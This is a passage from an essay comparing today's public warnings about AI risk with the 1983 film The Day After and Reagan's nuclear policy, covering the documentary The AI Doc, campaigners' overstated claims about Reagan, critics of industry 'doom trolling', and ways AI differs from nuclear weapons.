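| *Mission: Impossible* (Biden) | Yes, in 2023 | Yes, by an aide's account | Executive order, October 2023 | No | Order already in preparation |
| *AI 2027* (Vance) | Almost certainly, by May 2025 | Mildly, in an interview | Nothing known | No | No change to explain |
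| *International AI Safety Report* (Trump) | No record found | No record found | Nothing known | No | No change to explain |
| Hugging Face break-in (Congress) | Yes | Yes, in public | Bills and renewed talks; no law | Partly: press accounts of the sponsors' motive | Older proposals on AI |
| Hugging Face break-in (Trump) | Probably | Unclear | Voluntary accord, September 2026 | Partly: a clause on hacking | Companies' own interests |
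| Hinton's briefing (Congress) | Mostly Democrats | Yes, to reporters | Nothing known | No minutes | No change to explain |
| Security Council session (Trump) | Unclear; he had spoken the day before | Not known | Incident channel with China | No | Talks with China since the spring |

Of these, only the break-in plausibly affected what governments did, and the only evidence for that is a clause and some bills. Private records could change this assessment, as the release of Reagan's diary did for 1983.

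### The call for a *Day After* for AI

Some campaigners deliberately draw a parallel with nuclear weapons. The documentary *The AI Doc* opened in cinemas in the United States in March 2026. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who appear in it, discussed it on their podcast in the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*. They had been saying for a couple of years that the world needed "a Day After for AI".

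Raskin and Harris claim more about the film's effect on Reagan than the evidence supports. Raskin said Reagan wrote in his memoir that the film had changed his mind about whether the United States could win a nuclear war. But Reagan had already said in April 1982 that nobody could win one, and he describes no such change in the memoir. Harris told the story again in April 2026 on Sam Harris's podcast, in the episode *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said Reagan wrote of being depressed for several weeks, but Reagan did not mention weeks in his diary.

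Others repeat similar claims. Future of Life Institute's *X-risk News of the Week* calls fear of nuclear winter "one of the driving forces" behind the cuts in American and Russian arsenals. The title of StarTalk's podcast episode about *WarGames* and *The Day After*, *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War*, makes a stronger claim. Campaigners who plan their work on AI around these stories will probably expect too much of a single film.

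Harris made a better argument on the podcast, one that does not depend on Reagan having changed his mind. People who worry about AI may not know that their neighbours and relatives worry too. A film that everyone has seen, and knows others have seen, gives them what Harris calls "common knowledge", which makes it easier to act together. This is close to Craig's idea that *The Day After* gave Reagan cover. Harris's argument is plausible, but *The Day After* is the best test of it so far, and pollsters found almost no change in what viewers wanted the government to do. A documentary in cinemas has a much harder task because it lacks a national television audience.

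Daniel Kwan, one of the producers, said on the same podcast that AI is difficult to film because it could go wrong, or right, in so many ways that "you could make a million movies". Nuclear war, by contrast, has one basic worst case that a film-maker can show. Kwan's team built the documentary around one of the directors, who was expecting his first child and went looking for answers. Another producer, Ted Tremper, said they had interviewed more than 40 people on camera, including three of the five company heads they wanted, and had tried to represent the optimists as fairly as the pessimists.

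Kwan thought that once people had seen the nuclear worst case, they could all agree they did not want it. They did agree, but the main dispute was about how to prevent it. Hopkins and the freeze movement were both horrified by nuclear war but disagreed about whether more missiles would prevent one. A film that made everyone fear AI might leave them just as divided, with some wanting a ban and others wanting to beat China.

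Arguments from real events have a similar problem. The forum essay *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that institutions change when a single event forces people to face where they are heading, and gives Sputnik as an example. After the Soviet satellite's launch in 1957 shocked the United States, it founded a space agency, paid for more science teaching, and built missiles faster. The warning worked, but the United States responded by racing the Soviet Union.

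Some critics distrust the AI industry's warnings. In August 2026 Cal Newport, a computer scientist, accused the industry of "doom trolling", according to PBS's *Amanpour and Company* (2026). Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may be the part investors mainly notice. Tremper accepted that company heads hype the danger for their own reasons, but he thought it mattered that they were on record about it, whereas makers of leaded petrol and asbestos hid the harm. Zvi believes that most people who make frightening predictions about AI mean them but regard the consequences as somebody else's job. The motives behind the warnings do not settle whether they are true, so people who do not work for the companies need to check them, which is roughly the purpose of the accord's third layer.

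### What is different from 1983

Reagan and Gorbachev controlled the weapons they were discussing. Either could offer to scrap a missile, and Gorbachev could stop nuclear tests by giving an order. Private companies build the most advanced AI systems, so a president who becomes alarmed has to persuade or regulate them. The companies can also act without him. Altman told the Security Council that companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again, and Amodei promised to "slow down as much as necessary". A company head is in something like Gorbachev's position when he stopped testing, with the same worry that a rival will carry on.

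Some of the warnings about AI come from its developers. In 1983, the warnings about nuclear war came from scientists, doctors and film-makers outside the government, while officials defended the weapons. A politician can treat a developer's warning as especially credible, because the developer knows the system and has money to lose. He can also treat it as a sales pitch, or as a request for rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

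AI also has potential benefits that warheads never had. Under a nuclear freeze, Americans would have given up very little apart from deterrence. Altman talked to the council about new medicines, better schools and a more productive economy, and Trump expects enormous growth. A leader could accept everything Hinton says about the danger and still decide that the benefits are worth some risk, or that the country has to have them before China does. Campaigners therefore have to argue about how much risk to accept and how fast to go, which is harder to show in a film than a burning city.

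Finally, AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. In 1983 everybody knew what one atomic bomb had done to a city, and governments had decades of test results. Politicians are still arguing about whether the worst case with AI can happen at all, and the break-in at Hugging Face is far from settling the question. The lack of a disaster also makes agreements harder to design. Under the INF Treaty, each side counted the other's missiles and watched it destroy them. Amodei asked the Security Council for verification methods that could keep pace with AI, but governments have not yet agreed on what they would count.
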